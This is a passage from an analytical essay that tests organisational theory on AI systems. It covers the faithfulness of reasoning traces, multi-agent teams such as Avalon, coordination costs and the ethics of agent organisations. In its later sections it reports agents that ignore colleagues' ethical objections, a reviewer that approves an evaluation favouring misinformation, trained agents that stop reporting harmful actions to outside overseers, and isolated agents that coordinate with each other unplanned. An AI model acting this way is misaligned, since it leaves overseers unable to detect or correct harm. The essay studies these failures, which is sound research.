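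In a further experiment, a model fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues learned to detect false political headlines faster than a model without fine-tuning. Comparing the dialogue-trained model with one fine-tuned on monologues would show whether the dialogue form caused the difference.

Another approach is to train the conversational wording away. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers reduced its reward when correct answers contained words like "wait" and "actually". Its mathematics answers then averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a training run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the answers also became much shorter. To test Kim and colleagues' claim, the penalty would have to leave length and the number of attempts unchanged. If accuracy then stayed the same, the conversational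 style would not be what helped.

### Whether the writing reflects the computation

Even if dialogue improves accuracy, the written exchange may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the prompt and, when the hint affects the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models left out the hint in roughly 40% of cases. A debate can't be a full account of the decision if it never mentions a hint that determined the answer.

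Some debates in a model's reasoning may begin after the model has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after that point. An objection in such a trace might look like the work of a critic but have no chance of changing the answer.

But written reasoning sometimes does contribute to a model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude suggested that the text can hold intermediate results for the model. A model probably uses the text this way more on a hard Countdown puzzle than on an easy multiple-choice question.

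Researchers can test whether an objection in the model's reasoning affects its answer by deleting the objection, or replacing it with agreement, and letting the model continue. If the answer changes much more often than it does after similar edits elsewhere, the objection affected it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) looks for traces that vary with the model's answers in this way, but warns that such traces don't prove that the model reasons only through its text.

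Voices in a model's text take turns, while a transformer runs many processes at once. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that a written rationale can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways. Even if the network did contain something like members, the order of speakers in the text might be a poor guide to how those members interact.

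### Looking for the members

Even a perfectly faithful record of a model's reasoning would not show that there were several reasoners. One person can sincerely write down every doubt and correction, and the result might read like an argument between several people.

In a reasoning model, the same weights produce every voice. The voices could still be distinct members of a group, because different sets of features could be active for different voices. But all the voices share one context, so the "verifier" has access to everything the "associative expert" wrote, whereas separate agents exchanging messages can each hold information that the others lack. The text does carry information from one point in the reasoning to another, but the same network writes and reads it.

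Kim and colleagues also looked for internal differences, and found that steering the 8B model towards surprise made its traces activate about 316 more distinct personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones, after controlling for length. A language model sorted the features using short descriptions and classed 15,436 of the 32,768 as related to expertise. That category is so broad that almost any increase in the variety of the text would activate more of its features. A useful comparison would be with the 11,877 features in neither category. Also, when a feature for expressions of frustration activates, it shows only that the model represents frustration, which it might do while reading a novel.

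*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest independent test so far, although it was not meant to replicate the study. The researchers used four open models, three of them reasoning models, and eight roles such as planner, explorer and verifier. They prompted each model to adopt each role and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the role's direction.

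They then had another language model label each paragraph of reasoning with a role, and ranked the eight directions by how strongly the paragraph's activations aligned with them. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled role came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Random rankings would average

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.34.$$

The four models scored between 0.35 and 0.54. Ranking the roles by how often they occurred scored between 0.49 and 0.59, and did better in two of the four models. The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent ones. They didn't clearly outperform random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct. Steering towards or away from particular roles at particular stages improved accuracy in three models but reduced it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

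Herrmann and colleagues say that their term "polylogue" does not imply separate agents or voices. The weak match may be partly due to the labels, since one paragraph can explore and verify at the same time. Still, a match this weak gives little support to the idea that a change of voice in the text marks a change of speaker inside the model.

*a closer look at the societies of thought paper* suggests several internal processes that could produce the text Kim and colleagues observed. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful. It may represent reasoners with different roles and activate them in turn. Or it may combine several hypotheses internally in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Only the second would come close to a group with distinct members, and the published evidence doesn't favour it over the others.

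To show that a model contains distinct members, researchers would first have to find candidate parts in its activations and show that the same parts appear on new problems. They would then need a double dissociation. For example, disabling a verifier should impair error-catching but not planning, and disabling a planner should do the reverse. If the model stopped writing "but" without its verifier but still corrected its mistakes, that part would control style rather than verification. Researchers would also have to show that the parts communicate, for instance by changing what the verifier receives from the planner and checking whether the errors it flags change accordingly.

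Researchers could control for conversational wording by rewriting a reasoning trace as a plain monologue with the same steps and corrections, running the model on both versions, and comparing the activations. If activity still shifts between the candidate parts at the same steps, something besides conversational wording distinguishes them.

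## Testing organisational theory on teams of agents

The members of a team of agents are known from the start. Researchers can read every message, count who reads whose work, change the size of the team, and give the same task to one agent working alone. Economists can rarely do all of this with a company. The most detailed evidence on organisational theory comes from Avalon-M1-Mini, which has a CEO and up to eight hired specialists.

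### What Avalon's training rewarded

Zarov and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on 147 collections of tasks. For most of these, 16 organisations attempted the same task, and training compared each organisation's total reward with the group's average. The result applied equally to every token that any member had written, so training reinforced an idle specialist in an above-average organisation as strongly as the agent that did the work.

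A shared reward alone doesn't give agents a reason to divide the work, because a single agent that eventually gets the same result earns the same reward. The researchers therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. With the limit, working in parallel helps if it earns more reward before time runs out, though finishing early earns no bonus.

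The members differ only in their contexts, so swapping the contexts of a tester and a developer would also swap their jobs.

### The lead as a hub

The share of Lead Engineers among hires in software-building tasks stayed near 1% for the first 80 steps, then rose to 11%. Part of the rise could reflect longer projects, since the time limit also rose. But the share of lead roles also rose from about 2% to 8.2% on EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems on which every version of the model had the same 12-hour limit. This suggests the model had learned to hire leads.

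The lead also became the team's communication hub. Bolton and Dewatripont had predicted such a hub because each communication link uses resources. The other specialists read the lead's working record far more than anyone else's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often as they messaged another colleague. In 78% of teams, the lead was the member that others contacted most.

Radner expected managers' summaries to lighten the load on the level above, and Avalon's CEO did have a lighter load in teams with a lead. The CEO inspected the lead's record 25 times as often as other specialists' records, and it inspected those specialists 89% less than comparable specialists in teams without a lead. Leads also received about five times as much text from teammates as they passed up to the CEO, which looks like the condensing Radner described.

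But the lead was mainly a builder, and its working record was a verbatim log of everything it read and wrote. The CEO was therefore following the central piece of work itself rather than a summary, and saved time by reading one record instead of eight.

This arrangement is closer to the surgical team that the software engineer Frederick Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month*, crediting the idea to Harlan Mills. In such a team, one programmer does the central work and the others support it. A report by one of Avalon's Lead Engineers on a chess program fits this description. The engineer wrote that 1,150 of 1,270 tests now passed and listed which colleague was working on each group of remaining failures.

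Showing that communication costs *caused* the hierarchy is harder, because the software gives every organisation a CEO from the start and the model may be imitating companies. But Zarov and colleagues describe a relevant case from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. A team of 100 agents with only messaging tools was formalising mathematics, and about a dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead and everyone else. The team had no training on a collective reward like Avalon's, so a hierarchy can form without it. The same model's team stayed flat on a knowledge-base task. A habit copied from human companies should have appeared in both tasks, so the difference is some evidence that the structure depends on the work, as Galbraith's theory would predict, though the evidence comes from only one model on two tasks.

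A stronger test would directly vary the penalty for communicating, for instance by deducting time from the deadline for every message. If Bolton and Dewatripont's explanation is right, leads should become more common as the penalty increases. If the model is only imitating companies, the size of the penalty should make little difference.

### From component teams to build-and-review pipelines

The division of work also changed during training. Zarov and colleagues used a language model to classify the opening plans in 7,906 attempts at 15 software-building tasks, and its labels agreed with a human audit 95% of the time. The share of plans that gave each specialist a different component to build fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end. Plans in which one agent owned the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

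The early teams resemble the labourers who each dig a stretch of the same canal, and the later ones are more like Smith's pin-makers, who perform different operations on the same product. On three benchmarks not used in training, component plans fell by 45 percentage points and build-and-review plans rose by 21, which offset less than half of the decline.

Review became more common overall. The share of organisations in which at least one member judged another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of hires with titles such as "verifier" or "critic" rose from 13% to 26%. The number of tokens used to write and read reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour of the organisation's activity.

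Some of these reviews were very useful. In one mathematical task, a proof relied on the claim that any colouring of the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours includes two different numbers $x$ and $y$ that have the same colour as their sum $x + y$. A critic refuted this by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted another member's proof instead and received full marks.

Other reviews were wrong. In a task about drug toxicity, a specialist reviewing a colleague's reading of a molecule wrongly claimed that a ring of four carbon atoms had three, and the colleague had to correct the error. Both kinds of review count towards the 67%, so the rise shows that organisations spent more effort on checking, but not how much the checking improved their work. Researchers could measure the improvement by blocking review messages in half of the attempts and giving all teams the same amount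 of time.

### What coordination costs

Brooks is also the source of the argument that communication becomes unmanageable when everyone in a large team talks to everyone else. Zarov and colleagues compare two simple models. Suppose that each channel between two members takes a fraction $c$ of each one's time. If all $n$ members are in contact, each has $n-1$ channels, and the share of time they spend on coordination is

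$$u_{\text{full}} = c(n-1).$$

A reporting tree has only $n-1$ channels altogether. Each one takes time from two members, so the average share is

$$u_{\text{tree}} = \frac{2c(n-1)}{n}.$$

Full connection becomes impossible once $u_{\text{full}}$ reaches 100%, whereas the cost of a tree never exceeds $2c$, however large the team becomes.

The researchers measured the real share in 12,852 attempts at 21 long tasks by counting the time that members spent on messages, reports, hiring, the shared archive and each other's records. Organisations with a CEO and one specialist spent about 12% of their time this way. Both formulas reduce to $c$ for two members, so $c$ is about 12%. Zarov and colleagues instead chose, for each model, the $c$ that best fitted teams of all sizes, which gave 16.2% for the tree and 4.8% for full connection.

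| Members | Full connection, $c$ = 12% | Tree, $c$ = 12% | Full connection, $c$ = 4.8% | Tree, $c$ = 16.2% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| 8 | 84% | 21% | 34% | 28% | 30% |
| 9 | 96% | 21% | 38% | 29% | 29% |

With $c$ at 12%, nine fully connected members would spend 96% of their time coordinating, and members of a tree would spend 21%. The observed share was 29.1% for teams with nine members and 30.4% for all teams allowed eight hires, some of which hired fewer. Avalon's teams are therefore much closer to the tree, but they spent more than 24%, the upper limit for a tree of any size at this $c$. In this simple model, 29.1% corresponds to about 11 channels, compared with 8 for a tree of nine and 36 for full connection.

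Zarov and colleagues' version of the tree fits the largest teams well and overestimates the cost for the smallest, but it still explains 88% of the variation across team sizes. Their version of full connection does worse than predicting the average for every size.

Both methods mainly show that the share of time spent on coordination rises more slowly as teams grow. A tree would produce this pattern, but so would any arrangement in which members limit the time they give to colleagues. The comparison also depends on what counts as coordination. If time spent on the shared archive counts as ordinary work, the average share per agent falls from 21% to 12.5%, and the evidence for the tree over full connection weakens.

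Records of who contacted whom don't show a tree with the CEO at the top. Specialists spent only 1 to 3% of their time communicating with the CEO, whatever the size of the team. In teams allowed five to eight hires, the share of their time spent communicating with each other rose from 4.7% to about 12% during training. Some of that communication was presumably with the lead, but these figures don't separate the lead from the other specialists.

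The shape of the network also depends on the channel. When the number of specialists doubles, the number of pairs that exchange private messages roughly doubles, as it would in a wheel with one hub. The number of times agents read each other's records grows by a factor of about 3.7, close to the four expected if every agent read every other agent's records. An organisation chart based on messages would therefore show a hub with spokes, while one based on reading would look almost fully connected.

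Teams allowed five to eight hires earned the highest rewards when they spent 15 to 20% of their time on coordination. Teams allowed eight hires spent 30% on average, which may have been too much. But harder problems may both require more coordination and earn lower rewards, so coordinating less wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Larger teams wrote more code, but not in proportion to their size. The number of lines grew as $N^{0.41}$, where $N$ is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. Radner's model predicts diminishing returns of this general kind, because some members have to combine the partial results of others. On tasks where many different strategies could work, eight specialists wrote 3.9 times as much as one, compared with 1.9 times on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer. A fixed specification limits how much code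 a program needs, regardless of team size. The formula leaves out the CEO's own work, which makes growth look slower than it is.

### Whether the organisation itself helps

An organisation can behave as economists predict and still be no better than one agent. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose a criterion for deciding when an organisational principle is worth having. They call a principle $H$ constructive if a system $S$ that uses it does better on average, over a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, than the same system with a baseline principle $H_0$:

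$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}[R(S;H)] > \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}[R(S;H_0)]$$

Here $R$ is any performance measure the researcher chooses. The same team can pass or fail depending on $R$ and $H_0$, as Avalon illustrates.

The organisation with up to eight hires outperformed a single copy of the same model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. But it also wrote several times as many tokens, so Zarov and colleagues added two baselines on 14 of the benchmarks. In the first, one agent had to write as many tokens as the organisation before it could submit its answer. In the second, eight agents worked without any contact, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers. The scores are percentages.

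| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent thinking longer | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (searching for facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

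Across all 14 benchmarks, letting the single agent think for longer recovered about nine tenths of the organisation's gain. On the 11 where the organisation beat the single agent, longer thinking recovered about four fifths, but counting only those benchmarks favours the organisation. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more computation and did not require a manager or a division of labour.

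Comparing the organisation with the eight separate agents shows where coordination matters. The organisation did much better on JobBench, where members can divide the work and combine their results. The separate agents did better at searching for facts, probably because at least one of the eight attempts often succeeds and the copy that chooses the answer can recognise it.

The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each method would take if every agent wrote 50 tokens per second and never waited for a free processor. The single agent that thought longer would take about three times as long as the organisation, and the eight separate agents nearly twice as long. A proof would take the organisation 48 minutes and the single agent 132. The organisation's agents do much of their work at the same time, so only a quarter to a half of its tokens lie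 on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence.

Speed doesn't keep improving with size. On EdgeBench, organisations started slowly because they had to hire and plan. Those with up to two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and ended slightly ahead, scoring 19.2 and 19.8 out of 100 against its 18.5. The organisation with up to eight hires never pulled ahead and ended at 18.1. In a 1960 experiment, Mulder similarly found that human groups with a central hub did worse early and better late.

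Two other models did worse when they worked as organisations with a CEO, job titles and a message board. On 12 of 16 benchmarks, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small each scored lower as an organisation than as a single agent in the same software. Averaged over all 16, the organisations scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower, respectively. Nemotron has the same base model as Avalon, so their different results must come from later training. Neither Nemotron nor Inkling had been trained with this message board and these tools, which may explain the losses better than a general inability to cooperate.

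Avalon's advantage over a single agent may instead be overstated. About a fifth of its training attempts used one agent, but around 90% of the training tokens came from organisations. A comparison model trained entirely as a single agent might have narrowed or closed the gap, but the researchers lacked the computing power to train one.

### Comparing team structures

The result for one model is weak evidence about when teams help in general. Zarov and colleagues cite a broader comparison by Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied societies of thought. Kim's group tested five architectures in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computation, and found that coordination helped less as the single agent became stronger. A team built to compensate for a weak model may therefore be unnecessary with a better one.

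Adding agents to a fixed structure also brings diminishing returns. Qian and colleagues (2025) connected more than 1,000 agents in networks without loops and found that performance rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. The Opus 5.5 system card reports that scores on 24-hour tasks rose more and more slowly as teams grew from one agent to 100. It is harder to tell how much adding agents helps in the much larger teams in use by 2026. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, but did not attempt the problem with a single agent for comparison.

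Near decomposability helps explain which tasks suit a team. Nicholas Carlini used 16 agents in parallel to build a C compiler at Anthropic in 2026. Extra agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large bug, because nobody could divide it. OpenAI's documentation similarly recommends adding agents for concrete, independent pieces of work, and advises against it when many agents would have to keep changing the same material.

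Avalon's results fit this advice only partly. The organisation gained most on professional work and research, which members could divide, and did worse than a single agent on two of three coding benchmarks. But on the harder of those two, a team with up to two hires scored 35.3%, compared with 27.5% for one agent and 23.5% for a team with up to eight. That benchmark has only 51 tasks and Avalon attempted each one once, so the gap between one agent and the smaller team is four tasks. The same task may suit a small team and not a large one, but these results are too noisy to show this.

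### Whether good members make a good organisation

Developers train individual models to refuse harmful work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether teams of such models behave at least as well as their individual members, using 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical behaviour. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of agents had to write a proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, including discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team of programming agents had to build a system. One system recommended news articles from a collection in which fake stories attracted more views, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times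 as much as discharge.

Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved more of the business goals than single agents, but got lower ethics scores. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals by how well they followed the principles Anthropic had published for its models. Software got a higher ethics score if it recommended fewer fake stories or missed fewer cases of sepsis.

Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations of agents, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues left out refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points, so refusals accounted for about 22% of it. Human annotators who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

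The transcripts suggest two reasons. The first is that managers divided the task and left the ethical constraints out of the instructions for each piece. An agent responsible only for financial projections produced them without considering whether the plan was harmful, whereas a single agent could see the whole problem. Dividing a problem works well when the pieces are largely independent, but a requirement such as "don't discriminate" applies to every piece. The second reason is that organisations and single agents tended to choose different methods. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed rules against suspicious articles, while organisations mostly used a language model without such rules.

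The second reason is that objections didn't spread. Agents in the consultancy ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one of the software projects, an agent devised an evaluation that favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the evaluation without mentioning the conflict.

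These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from reading transcripts. A direct test would be to write the ethical constraint into every agent's instructions and check whether the gap narrowed. Shen and colleagues report that simply adding reviewers did not close it.

The organisation chart made little difference across 90 sampled versions of the consultancy, which had 3 to 16 agents in flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke or random arrangements. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the business and the ethics scores. A higher proportion of agents with benign instructions, rather than instructions to ignore ethics, raised ethics scores and lowered business scores. These results don't show that structure rarely matters, because writing one proposal may require too little coordination to reveal the advantages of any structure.

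The choice of model mattered a great deal. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and fitted

$$\text{score} = a + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 MN,$$

where $M$ is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, $N$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1, and $a$ is the starting level. The gap between an organisation and a single agent is $\beta_1$ for the older model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ for the newer one. If Opus 4.5 were simply more cautious everywhere, $\beta_2$ would change but $\beta_3$ would be zero. The table gives the gap in ethics scores, which here run from 0 to 1.

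| Setting | Gap for Opus 4.1 | Gap for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the first two settings the gap nearly disappeared, but the organisation also lost most of its business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically both alone and in a team, and the gap stayed the same.

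Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow team procedures, such as sending emails in the right format. Organisations are therefore not always less ethical than their members. But a good result for a single agent does not reliably predict how an organisation of its copies will behave, since even with the same model, whether the organisation was less ethical depended on the task.

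Avalon's members also behaved differently as training progressed. Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model in three scenarios where the right response was to refuse a harmful action and report it to a human. Agents almost always refused throughout training, but their reporting changed. In a scenario where agents could take control away from a human committee, every group reported a concern to an independent inspector at step 50, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% reported to the inspector or petitioned the committee. In a scenario involving a collective cyberattack, the share of groups with a member who reported it fell from 77% to zero. In the third, where engineers had to decide whether to sign a false safety report, reporting dropped and then largely recovered.

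Zarov and colleagues call this insularity and suggest that it arises because training rewarded helping the team but never rewarded contacting anyone outside it. They can't tell whether the collective reward was responsible, because they had no comparison model trained to work alone. They modelled the scenarios on a real incident. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had coordinated with each other without anyone having planned it.

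Members also cooperated less reliably when they had less reason to trust each other. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60%. But in a game where everyone gained most if at least six of eight players took a risk together, the share of players who took it fell from 98% to 56%. Players increasingly preferred a guaranteed payoff to relying on the others, though their reasoning didn't become more selfish. Training a model with a shared reward therefore doesn't ensure that it will cooperate in every group it joins.

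Failures like those in the consultancy are common enough that researchers have classified them. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The examples from Shen and colleagues' study would cover all three groups. A manager leaving out a constraint is a design fault, colleagues ignoring an objection is misalignment, and a reviewer approving a contradictory evaluation is inadequate checking.

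A taxonomy like this helps diagnose a failed project, but it doesn't show that working as a team caused the failure. A single agent can also forget a constraint or skip a check. Only the failures in the middle group require more than one agent, so a researcher who wants to attribute failures to the organisation should give the same tasks to a single agent and see which failures remain.

### Whether structure can make up for unreliable members

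Waites argues the opposite, that a well-designed organisation can be reliable even if its members are not. Companies don't assume that every employee is honest and careful, so they separate duties and have people check each other's work. His document-writing system applies this principle to seven agents. The Composer writes drafts, and the Corroborator, which can open the sources, checks them. If a draft passes, the Critic, which can't open the sources, scores it out of 100. Drafts that score below 85 go back to the Composer.

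The system worked on 474 projects and completed 69% of them. The Corroborator judged 52% of 733 documents to contain at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic scored the last draft an average of 25 points higher than the first.

In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results, which made an honest review impossible. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A later draft listed only what the search results contained, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis, though nobody had told it to refuse, and offered four alternatives. This response received a score of 85.

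None of this shows that the structure was responsible, because the study has no control group. Waites acknowledges this and describes his findings as reasons to run a controlled experiment. A single agent that drafted, checked and revised its own work with the same number of tokens might have improved as much. Scores also rise partly because of the procedure, which continues each project until the Critic's score reaches 85.

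Waites takes the 52% figure, a nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, as a sign that the Corroborator was exercising real judgement, but a Corroborator that chose at random would also reject about half. To measure its accuracy, people would have to check a sample of the documents. The refusal may also have been influenced by texts the Composer had access to about how institutions should handle impossible tasks. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without such texts, but that case had no control either.

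Waites's theory could be tested by changing one barrier at a time. One version of the system would let the Critic open the sources, another would merge the Critic with the Corroborator, and a third would use a single agent. Every version would get the same writing tasks and the same number of tokens, and human readers who didn't know which version had produced each text would count the unsupported claims. If he is right, the documents from the version that keeps access separate should contain the fewest. The result may be more complicated, though, because the agents in Shen and colleagues' study also had separate roles and reviewers, and the separation made it easier for an ethical constraint to get lost.

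## Checking which assumptions carry over from human organisations

Waites borrowed separation of duties from companies, where it works partly because a reviewer is unlikely to make the same mistake as the author. But copies of one model may well make the same mistake. Any argument borrowed from human organisations depends on some fact about people, so an investigator has to identify that fact and check whether it holds in the AI system.

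In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse used a distinction that helps in checking which assumptions carry over. The positive analogy between two systems is their known similarities, and the negative analogy is their known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the familiar system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits the terms to John Maynard Keynes, who used them in 1921. Research focuses on the neutral analogy because its features still need testing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded for hydrogen, but its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron.

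Sharing features with a familiar system is not enough for a conclusion to carry over to another. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for line segments, but swans of one colour gathering in groups is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked to the conclusion in the familiar system, and that the other system not be known to lack any essential property or cause. The causal requirement is arguably too strict in general. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning from 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without knowing the cause. But the requirement is easy to apply to theories of organisations, because they usually state their causes.

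### Five assumptions about members

Theories of human organisations commonly assume that members have limited capacity, private information and their own interests, are costly to hire and replace, and learn separately. The table compares these assumptions with the usual form of each kind of AI system. "Loss" means the measure of error that training reduces.

| Assumption | Team of agents | Mixture-of-experts model | Dense network | One model writing in several voices |
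|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Yes: a context holds only so much text | Yes: each expert has a fixed number of weights | Yes: the parts share a stream of fixed width | Yes for the model, unknown for the voices |
| Private information | Yes, if contexts are separate | Partly: experts have their own weights but read the same stream | Partly: earlier layers can't read what later ones write | No: every voice has access to the whole text |
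| Interests of its own | Unknown: depends on instructions and training | No: one loss trains every expert | No: one loss trains every part | Unknown: the voices may not belong to separate members |
| Costly to hire and replace | Mostly no: a new copy costs only computation, but lacks the old one's context | Partly: a new expert needs training | Partly: a new part needs training to fit the rest | No: a new voice takes a few words |
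| Learns separately | Within a task yes, but copies share their weights | Mostly no: experts train together, each on the tokens it receives | No: all parts train together | No: there is one set of weights |

One exception is FlexOlmo, whose experts train separately on different organisations' data. A "no" matters only if the conclusion depends on the assumption in that row. The models of Radner and of Bolton and Dewatripont concern the resources needed to process and pass on information and leave out conflicts of interest, so they can apply to a team of agents with the same goal.

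Other conclusions don't carry over to AI systems. A company may keep skilled staff through a quiet month because recruiting them again would cost more than their wages. A lead agent has no such reason to keep an idle specialist, unless the specialist's context contains something a new copy would have to work out again. If that repeated work is the only disadvantage of replacement, leads should keep specialists with long, useful histories and dismiss the others freely.

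### Conflicts of interest

Economists use principal-agent models to study delegation when an owner and a worker want different things and the owner can't observe the worker's effort. Suppose that hard work costs the worker $c$ and raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and that the owner pays a bonus $b$ for success. The worker will make the effort only if

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,b \ge c.$$

If hard work costs the worker the equivalent of €100 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the bonus for success has to be at least €250 to make the effort worthwhile. The same reasoning explains why owners pay for supervision.

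The argument depends on $c$ being a cost to the worker that the owner does not share. Attention heads have nothing like it. Gradient descent changes the weights $\theta_h$ of every head $h$ by the same rule,

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_h},$$

where $L$ is the loss of the whole network and $\eta$ is the size of the step. No head has a separate loss to weigh against $L$, so there is no conflict for a bonus or a supervisor to resolve.

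The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of a name that other heads promote. If an employee opposed colleagues in this way, a manager would look for a motive, such as a grudge. But the same loss trained both groups of heads, so a researcher should instead look for text on which the opposition improves predictions.

Under Avalon's shared reward, training reinforced idle specialists when their team succeeded. This looks even more like a conflict of interest, but it can happen without the specialists preferring idleness. Rewarding each specialist separately might solve that problem but create a real conflict. For instance, a reviewer rewarded for each bug it reports would have an incentive to report trivial ones.

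Principal-agent reasoning applies where designers have given parts of a system separate rewards. In Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, a worker was rewarded for obeying even a mistaken command, so its reward could conflict with the goal of the whole system. A trained model may also pursue something its developers didn't want, but that conflict between the developers and the model gives no reason to expect one between two of the model's heads.

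### What interrupts training

Hora's advantage over Tempus depends on telephone calls that destroy unfinished work. Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution as well as manufacture, but Chirimuuta doubts that it does. Evolution often gives an existing part a second function, which ties it to parts elsewhere. She cites Bechtel and Bich's argument that evolution is therefore more likely to produce "heterarchies", in which parts at different levels influence each other and no top part controls the rest.

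Training a neural network is even less like making watches. Tempus needed subassemblies only because his unfinished watches fell apart when he put them down. Developers save a network's weights at intervals, so after a crash they lose only the work since the last save, whether or not the network has modules.

Chirimuuta quotes a second argument for modules from the neuroscientist David Marr. Without modules, improving one part of a system requires many simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere, so the system is hard for a designer or evolution to improve. Gradient descent, however, changes all the parts at every step. Suppose the outputs of two parts, $a$ and $b$, have to add up to 10, and the loss is $(a+b-10)^2$. They start at 4 and 6, then training on another task raises $a$ to 5. The slope of the loss is now 2 for each of them. With a step size of 0.25, both fall by 0.5, to 4.5 and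 5.5, and the sum is 10 again. Part $b$ has adjusted to a change in part $a$ without any boundary between them. Training a real network takes many such steps, but the network doesn't have to be modular for them to work.

The watchmaker argument therefore gives little reason to expect departments in a dense network. Departments might still arise for other reasons, such as the penalty on connections in Mengistu and colleagues' experiments. In training, the closest equivalent to the telephone calls that interrupt the watchmakers is probably new data that overwrites an earlier skill. Researchers could train some networks on several tasks in turn and others on the same data mixed together. If interruptions favour modules, the first group should be more modular.

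The argument applies better to teams of agents. An agent that crashes or runs out of context can lose everything it has not saved, so dividing a project into pieces that agents finish and save protects the work, as Hora's subassemblies did. The benefit should shrink as crashes become rarer.

### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a document. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. In general, if each misses a fraction $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the fraction that both miss is

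$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this is 12%, three times as much. With $\rho = 1$, it is 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

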